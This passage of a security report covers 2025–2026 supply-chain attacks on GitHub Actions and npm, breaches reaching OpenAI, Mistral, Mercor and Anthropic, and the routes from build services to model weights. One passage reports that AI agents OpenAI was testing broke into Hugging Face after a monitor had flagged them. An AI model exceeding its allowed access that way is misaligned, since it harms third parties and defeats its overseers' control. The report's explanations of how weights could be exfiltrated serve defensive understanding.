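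GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set November 19, 2025, as the date for revoking every "classic" token, the older kind. GitHub didn't revoke them until December 9, according to its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). The second Shai-Hulud worm broke out between those dates, on November 24. It's unclear how many of the tokens it used were classic, but revoking them on time would at least have made those useless. Developers who log in to npm from the command line now get a two-hour session.

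Automated jobs can't complete a second login step, so npm still offers tokens that skip it. Since July 2026, these tokens can't create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's trusted publishing settings, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Publishing isn't among the restricted actions, so a thief may still be able to release malware with a stolen token.

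Trusted publishing removes the stored token, and since April 2026 it has also worked for CircleCI jobs. But TanStack used trusted publishing and was still compromised, because the attackers' code ran inside the release workflow. Staged publishing, which GitHub added in May 2026, addresses this weakness by holding each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Both features are optional.

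Version 12 of npm no longer runs a package's install scripts unless the user has approved them. The malicious Nx packages and both 2025 versions of Shai-Hulud relied on these scripts, though part of the Miasma campaign had already stopped using them by June 2026.

### Safer workflows in 2026

Several attacks began with `pull_request_target`, a trigger that can expose a project's secrets to outsiders' forks. Projects also use it for harmless tasks such as labeling proposed changes.

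GitHub's first change, described in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (November 2025), was to always run `pull_request_target` workflows from the repository's default branch. Attackers can therefore no longer use a faulty copy left on an old branch. Nx's attackers probably used such a copy of the project's title-checking workflow after its developers had tried to undo the mistake.

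In June 2026, GitHub changed `actions/checkout`, the action that copies code onto the runner (GitHub, 2026). Version 7 blocks the common ways of fetching a fork's code under the `pull_request_target` trigger, and GitHub extended the change to the older supported versions on July 16. A project can opt out with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting. The check doesn't cover workflows that fetch the code by other means, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*.

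Later in June, GitHub made the shared cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This closed the path that the TanStack attackers had used six weeks earlier.

The broadest change is a default block on the trigger in public repositories. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the company postponed the block by a month and scheduled two trials of two hours each in November so that projects could see what would break. Projects that need the trigger can allow it for specific workflows.

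The block is part of a set of rules that let an administrator decide who and what can start a workflow. Smith (2026) describes them in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* as separating the right to change code from the right to run jobs. These rules could have limited wfx-loot, which reached many repositories through collaborators' accounts, because an owner could have let outside collaborators write code without letting them start workflows.

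| Safeguard | Date | Default | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning rule and block list | August 15, 2025 | Off | The user's administrator |
| Immutable releases | October 28, 2025 | Off | The action's owner |
| Shorter npm tokens, classic tokens revoked | September–December 2025 | On | Nobody, but maintainers must renew tokens |
| Staged publishing on npm | May 2026 | Off | The package's maintainer |
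| Safer checkout | June 18, 2026; older versions July 16 | On | Users who pinned an older version must update |
| Read-only cache for outsiders' triggers | June 26, 2026 | On | Nobody |
| Hold on suspicious runs | July 28, 2026 | On in public repositories | A collaborator reviews each held run |
| Lockfiles | October 28, 2026 | Off | The workflow's owner, unless an administrator requires them |
| Block on `pull_request_target` | Scheduled for December 2, 2026 | On in public repositories | Projects that need the trigger must allow it |

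Two other safeguards were still in preview. One logs the outbound connections of build jobs, and GitHub plans to let customers block those connections later. The other is a package firewall, which GitHub (2026) opened to Enterprise Cloud customers in October. It checks packages for signs of malware before a runner receives them, but customers have to configure their runners to use it.

The planned safeguard most relevant to stolen GitHub tokens is "scoped secrets", which GitHub announced in March 2026 and hoped to release within six months. It would let a company tie a secret to one approved workflow, so that a modified workflow wouldn't receive it. GitHub's summary of what it had released by July doesn't include the feature. In November the wfx-loot attacker was still collecting secrets by changing existing workflows.

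### What pinning leaves open

A pinned action can still download other code when it runs, as Codecov's action did with the Bash Uploader. Lockfiles don't solve this, because they record actions rather than everything an action may fetch. In *Help Shape Workflow Dependency Locking*, a public discussion of the feature, one action's author said it can load any number of external dictionaries chosen by the user, so they couldn't all be listed in advance.

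The pinned version may already be malicious. A developer who pinned changed-files on the evening of March 14, 2025, using the current hash for a tag, would have locked in the attackers' code. A hash can also mislead a reviewer, because it may identify a commit from a fork, as in the reviewdog attack. The reviewer therefore has to check that the commit is part of the project. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, calls this kind of commit an "impostor commit" and notes that the security company Chainguard demonstrated the problem in 2023.

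Waiting before adopting a new version reduces this danger. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, unless it is a security fix. None of the altered versions of changed-files, trivy-action or LiteLLM stayed available for a full day, so a three-day wait would have avoided all of them.

Pinning also delays security fixes. When GitHub extended the safer checkout to older versions, workflows that named `actions/checkout@v4` received it automatically. Workflows pinned to a hash or an exact version had to be updated, and version 1 never received the change, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. Projects that had followed GitHub's advice to pin therefore got the protection later than those that hadn't, unless they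 updated promptly.

### How many projects pin their actions?

Good figures are scarce, and the best is still GitGuardian's 30% for changed-files. That figure covers only one action, and it counts workflow changes rather than projects, so a project that edited its workflow often would count several times.

Other sources agree that most projects don't pin, but give no numbers. RWX, which sells a competing build service, makes this claim in *GitHub Actions is Vulnerable to Supply Chain Attacks* and notes that GitHub's own instructions for `actions/checkout` recommended a movable tag. A French engineer's blog, blog.stephane-robert.info, says that the "overwhelming majority" of workflows use movable tags for checkout.

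Attackers' behavior is indirect evidence that most users have not pinned their actions. In May 2026, nine months after the pinning rule became available, attackers moved every existing tag of the action actions-cool/issues-helper to malicious code, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Hijacks actions-cool Tags*. They would have little reason to keep using this method if most users had pinned.

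### The attacks against the safeguards

The verdicts in the table below apply only if the victim, or the project the attackers used to reach it, had already turned the safeguard on. "Stopped" means the attack would have failed as carried out, though the attackers might have found another way in. The last column covers the changes to triggers, checkout and the cache, and the hold on suspicious runs. The Safe and Vercel breaches aren't in the table because they began with stolen sessions or permissions, which these settings don't affect.

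| Attack | Pinning or lockfiles | Immutable releases | npm changes | Safer workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov, 2021 | Irrelevant: jobs downloaded the newest script each time | Irrelevant: the script was in Codecov's own cloud storage | Irrelevant: the script didn't come from npm | Irrelevant: the attacker didn't change a workflow |
| CircleCI, 2022–23 | Irrelevant: no malicious action ran | Irrelevant: no release changed | Limited: trusted publishing would have left no npm tokens to steal | Irrelevant: the attacker copied CircleCI's databases |
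| tj-actions, March 2025 | Stopped: users would have kept running the old code | Limited: protects exact versions but not movable tags | Irrelevant: the action didn't come from npm | Stopped: the theft from SpotBugs used the blocked trigger |
| Nx, August 2025 | Irrelevant: the flaw was in Nx's own workflow | Irrelevant: the attackers published new npm versions | Limited: npm 12 runs install scripts only with approval | Stopped: the title check used the blocked trigger |
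| Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025 | Irrelevant: it spread through libraries, not actions | Irrelevant: it published new npm versions | Limited: tokens expire sooner and install scripts need approval | Irrelevant: it spread when people installed packages |
| GhostAction, Gheist and wfx-loot, 2025–26 | Irrelevant: the attackers added their own code | Irrelevant: they didn't need to alter a release | Limited: trusted publishing leaves no npm token to steal | Limited: the hold stopped public Gheist runs but missed many others |
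| Trivy, March 2026 | Limited: protects against the altered action but not the altered scanner | Limited: the attackers could still publish a new version | Irrelevant: Trivy didn't come from npm | Stopped: the first token theft used the blocked trigger |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Irrelevant: the job installed Trivy directly on CircleCI | Irrelevant: the job accepted a new malicious version | Irrelevant: LiteLLM is on PyPI, which has its own trusted publishing | Irrelevant: the job ran on CircleCI |
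| TanStack, May 2026 | Irrelevant: the malicious code came from a fork | Irrelevant: the attackers published new npm versions | Limited: staged publishing would have added a human check | Stopped: the outsider's job couldn't have altered the cache |
| Red Hat (Miasma), June 2026 | Irrelevant: the attackers changed Red Hat's own code | Irrelevant: they published new npm versions | Limited: staged publishing would have added a human check | Irrelevant: they used an employee's account, not a fork |
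| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Irrelevant: the attacker used the project's own release process | Irrelevant: the attacker published a new version | Irrelevant: LiteLLM is on PyPI | Irrelevant: the attacker had an owner's token and could change the settings |

The verdict on TanStack is the firmest in the last column, because the read-only cache would have stopped the attack even if the developers had allowed the blocked trigger. They might well have allowed it, since they wanted to measure changes from forks. If Nx had allowed the trigger for its title check, an attacker could still have run commands there. The workflow inserted a title into a command and didn't need to fetch the fork's code, so the safer checkout would have made no difference.

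### Optional settings or safe defaults?

GitHub argues that its customers are too varied for one strict configuration. In its March 2026 roadmap, it describes Actions as "flexible by design" and concedes that commit hashes are hard to manage at scale. Some projects need the dangerous trigger for legitimate work, such as tests that use a private package registry. GitHub therefore lets administrators run new rules in a trial mode, which reports what the rules would block without stopping any jobs.

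A sudden change can also break software that people depend on. Houwing explains that GitHub added a setting in 2022 to stop workflows from approving proposed changes, but left it off so that existing workflows would keep working. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) predicts that npm 12 will break builds whose owners never checked what runs during installation.

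Critics reply that optional protection mostly reaches people who already take care. According to InfoQ, GitHub turned on only its milder changes for everyone. Projects have to choose the two strongest protections, trusted publishing and staged publishing, for themselves, and only some have done so. The French technology site LeMagIT similarly argues in *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use its tools.

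GitHub has also been slow to change defaults after researchers exposed a danger. Its Security Lab described attacks through `pull_request_target` in 2021, five years before the scheduled block. In 2024, the researcher Adnan Khan showed how an outsider could alter the build cache. That December, attackers used this technique against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, causing the library's own release workflow to build two malicious versions. GitHub closed this route 18 months later, after the attack on TanStack.

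Some programmers think GitHub has chosen the wrong protections. In an online discussion reported by InfoQ, one commenter wanted authors to sign their own packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s, and said npm had rejected this for a decade. Another replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. LiteLLM's release process did so in October 2026, although attackers would have found it harder to get a signature if the key had been kept outside the build system.

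The attacks so far suggest that safeguards work better when they are on by default. The automatic hold stopped every public Gheist run that Wiz checked, while the optional pinning rule had been available for seven months when attackers moved Trivy's tags. GitHub's decision to give projects a month to prepare for the trigger block is reasonable, but its five-year wait before that is hard to justify. Neither the hold nor the trigger block covers private repositories. This is a large gap because an attacker with an employee's stolen token can propose changes there, even though strangers usually can't.

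## What have such attacks reached inside AI companies?

In 2026, attacks on developer tools reached a software-signing job, employees' devices, stored credentials and internal source code at AI companies. Researchers looking for security flaws also got into OpenAI's main code repository through its public discussion forum. None of the companies described here has reported losing model weights. But most public information about how far these intrusions went comes from the companies, and outsiders have been able to check very little of it.

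### OpenAI and the Axios hijack, March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to exchange data with web servers. On March 31, 2026, hijackers published a malicious version of it, 1.14.1. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reports that the hijackers are believed to be linked to North Korea.

A GitHub Actions workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. This workflow signed the company's Mac programs, including ChatGPT Desktop and the coding tool Codex, so it had access to OpenAI's signing certificate and notarization credentials. A Mac uses the certificate to confirm that a program comes from OpenAI. Notarization is the process in which Apple scans and approves a program before release. Someone who stole the certificate and the credentials could have made malware that looked like ChatGPT and opened on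 a Mac without the usual warning.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely" not copied the certificate. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to the order of events in the job, which suggests that the malware ran before the workflow had loaded the certificate. Outsiders could test this explanation if they had the job's records. OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway.

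The company traced the incident to two mistakes in the workflow, which named an action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age would have been the more reliable defense, because a job limited to packages at least a few days old couldn't have installed Axios 1.14.1 on the day it appeared. Pinning the action to a commit hash might not have been enough, since a pinned action can still fetch the newest version of a library.

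OpenAI issued a new certificate but scheduled the full revocation of the old one for May 8, 38 days after the malware ran. Revoking it at once could have stopped Macs from opening newly downloaded, genuine OpenAI programs. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Macs would then block a fake program by default, though users could override this. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations and found none it hadn't expected.

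The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It had hired an outside forensics firm to help, but didn't name the firm or publish the firm's report with its own account.

### OpenAI and the TanStack worm, May 2026

About six weeks later, the worm that spread through TanStack's packages infected two OpenAI employees' devices. From there it reached some of the internal source code repositories they could access. OpenAI confirmed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that "limited credential material" was stolen from these repositories, and said the attack affected no other information or code in them.

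The repositories contained certificates for signing OpenAI's programs for Windows, Macs and iPhones, and the company listed its Android signing keys as affected too. It didn't say whether the attackers had copied any of them. It decided to replace them all, so Mac users had to update their programs for the second time in two months. OpenAI had planned May 8 as the date to finish revoking the Mac certificate from the Axios incident, three days before the TanStack attack exposed its replacement.

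Since the Axios hijack, OpenAI had been giving more protection to the credentials in its build jobs, setting a minimum age for packages, and adding software to check the provenance of new ones. But it was introducing these measures in stages, and the two devices didn't yet have the settings that would have blocked the malicious package. The minimum age was probably the setting that would have blocked it, because TanStack's infected packages had valid provenance and would have passed a provenance check.

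OpenAI isolated the devices, ended user sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy new code, which would have made it harder to change live software with a stolen credential. The company again hired a forensics firm. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or used the stolen credentials.

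In the Axios case, the malware ran inside one job and mainly endangered the certificate that job used. An employee's device can expose much more, because the employee needs access to many repositories, and each may contain credentials for other systems.

### Mistral's disputed repositories

The same worm reached the French AI company Mistral and spread further through its software development kits, the libraries that customers' programs use to call its models. Mistral (2026) published an advisory about the infected versions on May 12. The attackers uploaded nine infected versions of three npm packages late on May 11 and one infected PyPI release soon after midnight. Each was available for about three hours.

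According to Mistral, the npm versions couldn't do any harm because they referred to a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version worked on Linux computers, collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded the library. Mistral told anyone who had installed an affected package to replace every secret that their machine could access.

Mistral's investigation found that the attack involved one developer's device, "with no impact on Mistral global infrastructure." The company closed the investigation on May 14, two days after the advisory appeared.

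TeamPCP claimed to have much more. It offered to sell about 5 gigabytes of data from roughly 450 internal Mistral AI repositories (Apostol, *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*) for $25,000 (Durand, 2026, *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI*).

Mistral's advisory doesn't mention stolen repositories, but "global infrastructure" is too vague to rule them out, since a company may not count code it keeps with an outside host as part of its infrastructure. By May 20, according to Durand, Mistral was speaking of "non-critical" repositories. This suggests that the company accepted that the attackers had reached some of its code and mainly disputed its importance. The threat to publish the files was still open a month later, when Durand (2026), in *Mistral AI menacé par une fuite de 450 dépôts privés*, discussed what the files might reveal.

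On September 17, someone on a criminal forum advertised Mistral's source code for sale. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company denied any intrusion into its systems. But the code closely resembled the material from May, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports. If it was the same code, the seller could have had genuine files and Mistral could still be right that nobody had broken in again.

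Five gigabytes is too little to hold the weights of a large model, which can take up terabytes, but it is enough for a lot of source code, which often contains secrets. The figure of 450 repositories remains unconfirmed, since Mistral hasn't named an outside investigator, and the attackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### From a forum to OpenAI's code, July 2026

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code without attacking a build service. They started with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse, and lets people log in with their OpenAI accounts.

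On July 23 the researchers began to examine how the forum handled uploaded images. They controlled the forum by 06:00 UTC on July 25, according to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). The forum's server held users' login tokens, which also worked on ChatGPT, although a forum does not need that access. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees.

At least one of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub repositories. That afternoon the researchers used the employee's Codex to propose a change to OpenAI's "monorepo", a single repository that holds a large part of the company's code. The change would only have added the team's name and social media links to a documentation file, and OpenAI didn't accept it. But by submitting it, the researchers proved that an outsider could act inside the repository.

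The researchers had sent OpenAI their first report that morning, before they entered the employee's account. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC, and OpenAI confirmed at 22:49, about 14 hours after the report, that it had fixed the problem. It later paid them $6,500 and said that this was only for the flaw in its own systems, and that its reward program excluded tests on the forum.

That flaw was in the permissions of the forum's tokens. OpenAI has since narrowed those permissions and revoked the affected tokens and sessions, according to 金融界's *Claude帮黑客攻进OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In this theft, as in the breach of Vercel three months earlier, the intruder got in with a token that an outside service held for an employee, and the token gave access to far more than that service needed.

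It is less clear how much of OpenAI's code the researchers saw. They wrote that they proposed the change to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. The Journal reported that they also read some files through ChatGPT, then stopped when they realized the material might be sensitive. OpenAI said its review of GitHub found only "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes, according to 张 in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*.

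*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a claim by the Journal's sources that the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". These include code that makes models run faster and more efficiently. People familiar with the repository said it doesn't contain model weights. They are probably in a position to know, but they are unnamed.

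The researchers pointed out that people also connect ChatGPT and Codex to email and to the workplace chat service Slack, so a less scrupulous intruder could have gone further. The attack did not require a large team. Hacktron's chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, described the team as three ordinary people with Claude and Codex subscriptions, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code that broke into the forum. Until OpenAI fixed the flaw, anyone else who took control of the forum could have done the same. Only records from before July 25 could show whether anyone did.

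### Mercor and other suppliers

An AI company can also lose secrets through a supplier. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In early April 2026, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 24.

The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses court filings and the hackers' claims to break the data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

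Mercor hasn't confirmed these amounts. It hired outside forensics experts, but its spokesperson didn't immediately answer questions about Lapsus$, according to Smalley in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, notes that it was also unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Security researchers think TeamPCP, the group suspected of the LiteLLM attack, had begun working with Lapsus$. If so, TeamPCP may have passed on the stolen credentials or access gained with them.

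For the AI companies, the most sensitive material would be what Mercor knew about their methods, such as how they choose training data and want experts to label it. Several competitors used Mercor, so one breach could have exposed all of them. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its private datasets, and said its users' data was safe, according to Benzinga. In early April, Google was reportedly still assessing the breach, and Anthropic hadn't commented publicly.

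Later that month, the Mercor data appears to have helped outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Members of an online forum got access to it using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they worked out where to find the model partly from details in the Mercor data. These details concerned Anthropic's past practices and let the group guess the location, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026).

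The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the access was real. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment.

The group could use Mythos but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could end the access by disabling the credentials. The incident still shows how several small exposures can combine. Attackers got into LiteLLM through a security scanner and into Mercor through LiteLLM, and what they took from Mercor then made a contractor's login more useful.

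Two other leaks were less serious. OpenAI said that a breach at Mixpanel, one of its analytics providers, exposed some information about OpenAI's users but no account credentials or tokens. It then removed Mixpanel from its products. In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool Claude Code in a file on npm, according to the security company Halborn. No attacker was involved, but Anthropic, like Codecov, had released a file containing more than it intended.

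### "No evidence of access" and evidence of no access

Companies usually report that they have found no evidence of access to their most valuable systems. How much this means depends on what evidence an intruder would have left. Suppose a thief steals a database password. If the company records every login to the database, keeps the records for a year and stores them where the thief can't alter them, finding no suspicious logins is strong evidence that nobody got in. A company that deletes its records after a week, or never kept any, can truthfully report the same thing, but its report is almost no evidence that the thief stayed out.

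| Case | What the intruders or malware reached | What the company says they didn't reach | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Axios | A job that signs Mac programs | User data, other systems, released software; probably the certificate | OpenAI and an unnamed forensics firm |
| OpenAI, TanStack | Two devices, and credentials in internal repositories | Customer data, production systems, other code | OpenAI and an unnamed forensics firm |
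| Mistral | One device; about 450 repositories, according to TeamPCP | "Global infrastructure" | Mistral; no outside firm named |
| OpenAI, Hacktron | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and the main code repository | Anything beyond "limited reads" on GitHub | OpenAI; the proposed change proves the access |
| Mercor | Up to four terabytes, according to Lapsus$ | No limits stated | Outside experts hired by Mercor |
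| Anthropic, Mythos | Use of an unreleased model | Anthropic's core systems | Anthropic; Bloomberg saw a demonstration of the access |

The claims in the table's third column vary in strength. OpenAI gave a reason why the malware probably couldn't have copied the signing certificate. Its statement that thieves took only limited credentials in May is also fairly specific, but its reliability depends on how completely OpenAI had recorded what left its repositories, which the company didn't describe. Anthropic's statement is the weakest of the three because the company made it while its investigation was still under way.

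Early statements of this kind have turned out to be wrong, including Twilio's after the Codecov breach and CrowdSec's about its client data. TechRadar reported that after the LiteLLM data surfaced in August 2026, independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found they still worked, even though the organization concerned insisted it had replaced them.

Hiring outside experts helps, but the company usually decides what they examine and what the public learns. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, weeks after a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in three researchers from the nonprofit METR and Redwood Research to review the break-in, but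 OpenAI set the terms, and the review didn't cover a separate compromise of its own infrastructure.

The public may also never hear of a breach. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 that a hacker had got into its internal messaging system, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI. It considered telling them unnecessary because the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed other incidents it had kept private and announced a new disclosure policy. A company that discloses more will have a longer list of known breaches even if its security is no weaker, so these disclosures make OpenAI look worse than its competitors.

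LiteLLM's account of its October 2026 breach is easier to check. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes the attack step by step, and Socket separately found traces that support part of the account.

An AI lab could offer better evidence that its weights weren't stolen than that its passwords weren't, because weight files are much larger. A lab with complete records of the data leaving its weight servers could show that no transfer that large took place. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral described such records in its statements about the 2026 supply-chain attacks.

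## How much of a lab's path to its weights runs through build and developer services?

According to public evidence, each of the seven steps between an OpenAI employee's login and the stored model weights involves an outside company. Build and developer services cover three of these steps: the code repository, the build job and the package store. An attacker who breaks into one of these services could probably copy source code immediately. Getting the weights would normally take more credentials or approvals, though altered code could reach the weights with few additional ones.

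### The seven links

When a researcher changes code to make a model answer faster, the change goes from their employee account through the repository, a build job and a container store, as it would for any web service. A cluster scheduler, the program that decides which machines run which jobs, then starts the new container image on a group of servers. This serving job loads the weights from storage into memory and begins answering users. Training follows much the same path, except that the job also writes new weights to storage.

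Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes the computers the company used for training and research. They ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and employees' access depended on Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, assigned the jobs. OpenAI also built and tested this infrastructure with an automated build (CI/CD) service, which it didn't name, so at least some build jobs were on the path to the weights. Because the service had access to secrets, OpenAI limited who could create or start those jobs.

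Parts of this description may be out of date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and cut back standing privileges, the access rights that people or programs hold permanently.

Two incidents in 2026 showed more of what OpenAI uses GitHub for. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's main code repository, which was on GitHub, and the harmless change they proposed there was number 1,186,742, according to rootxharsh and colleagues. GitHub numbers a repository's proposed changes and issue reports in a single sequence, so OpenAI had probably put more than a million of them through GitHub by July 2026. The Axios hijack revealed that OpenAI used GitHub Actions to sign its Mac programs, and that the signing job downloaded outside packages.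 Neither incident showed whether GitHub Actions also builds the software for the research clusters.

Another supplier, Cisco (2026), says that OpenAI chose its Isovalent networking software to help secure critical infrastructure. The software manages connections between jobs in a Kubernetes cluster.

| Link | Outside service at OpenAI | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Employee identity | Microsoft's Entra ID, in 2024 | Whether one login opens both office applications and research systems |
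| Code repository | GitHub, in 2026 | Whether it holds the code that loads the weights |
| Build job | GitHub Actions for signing Mac programs, in 2026 | Which service builds the research infrastructure |
| Container or package store | npm, which supplied packages to a build job and to employees' devices in 2026 | Where OpenAI stores the clusters' container images, and who can replace them |
| Cluster scheduler | Kubernetes on Azure, in 2024; Cisco's networking software, in 2026 | Whether Microsoft or OpenAI operates the scheduler, and which clusters use Cisco's software |
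| Training or serving job | Azure machines, in 2024 | How many jobs can read weights, and how much outside code they load |
| Weight storage | Azure, in 2024 | Whether other companies now store copies |

The 2024 evidence covers OpenAI's research environment. Research is one of five settings in which RAND says a lab has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation on another organization's computers. A model in public use may run on different machines from one still in research, and its weights may reach those machines by a different path.

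Microsoft owns GitHub, and GitHub owns npm, so one company provides at least part of each of the seven links. These are separate systems, and breaking into one doesn't automatically give access to the others, but a failure in something they share can affect several at once. RAND cites a case in which attackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens and got into accounts at dozens of organizations. Suppliers also depend on other suppliers. RAND names Microsoft and Cisco among the companies affected by the attack on SolarWinds.

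Anthropic has published more about its security controls than the incidents have revealed about its suppliers. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls that it introduced in 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, one of its internal standards. Two people must authorize access to the weights, employees' computers run only approved programs, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Readers can't tell from these controls which companies host Anthropic's code or run its build jobs.

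The table leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose suppliers can't reliably be inferred from OpenAI's. Google, for example, sells cloud computing, so a service that OpenAI rents from Microsoft may be internal at Google. An internal build service can hold as many credentials as a hosted one, but an attacker can't reach it by breaking into a vendor that thousands of companies share.

### Three routes from a breached build service

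An attacker might find a credential that can read the weight storage and use it to download the files. A lab blocks this direct route when it requires approval for access to the weights.

The attacker could instead alter a program that later runs where the weights are loaded. This doesn't require a storage credential, because the job that runs the program already has one. A serving job needs the weights in usable form to answer questions, so encrypting the stored files doesn't protect them from hostile code inside that job. CircleCI's encryption failed for a similar reason.

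On the knowledge route, the attacker copies source code or research documents that help a rival build its own model. The attacker doesn't take the weights, so the controls around them make no difference.

RAND's 2024 study, which focuses on the theft of weights, lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, based on published cases and interviews with 32 experts. It names code repositories, CI/CD systems, stores of compiled programs and workplace software such as Slack as services that someone could exploit in a supply-chain attack. It gives GitHub as an example of a vendor with access to a lab's data.

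RAND also warns that separate kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights. Extra spending to defend one path therefore doesn't compensate for a gap in another. For example, a lab may guard its main storage extremely well and still lose the weights because a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to the knowledge route, covering what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 methods of attack, six of them new. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems and the open-source software that labs depend on. They thought weak attackers would find it much harder to compromise hardware suppliers.

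Stolen knowledge is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because a training method helps only those with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But they can apply it to every later model, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing for the same result. Stolen code could close much of that gap if the rival could understand and adapt it.

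An attacker who copies a repository to learn training methods may also find information that helps them reach the weights. Source code can contain secrets, and it often shows where a company keeps its data and which programs can read it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their staff, time and money, and defines a security level to match each. The levels are cumulative. The last column below lists only the requirements that bear most on build services and separate layers of defense.

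| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Check the reputation of outside software before using it |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Review suppliers' security; keep weights on servers, not on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Keep an inventory of software; hold suppliers to the lab's own standard; two independent layers of security |
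| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SLSA Level 3 for all software; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source; eight independent layers |

TeamPCP probably belongs in the third class, and the more capable North Korean groups in the fourth. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 controls mainly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for states, which is closest to RAND's third level. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organization could yet reach the fifth level.

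The software requirement at the fourth level looks weaker now than when RAND wrote it. The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 had valid provenance at SLSA Level 3, so a lab that accepted any package meeting the standard could have installed them.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. For example, some thought a lab couldn't secure its weights without drastically cutting the number of people with access to them, perhaps to a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters for attacks through developer services because each authorized person has an account or laptop that an attacker can use.

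### What an attacker would still need at one hypothetical lab

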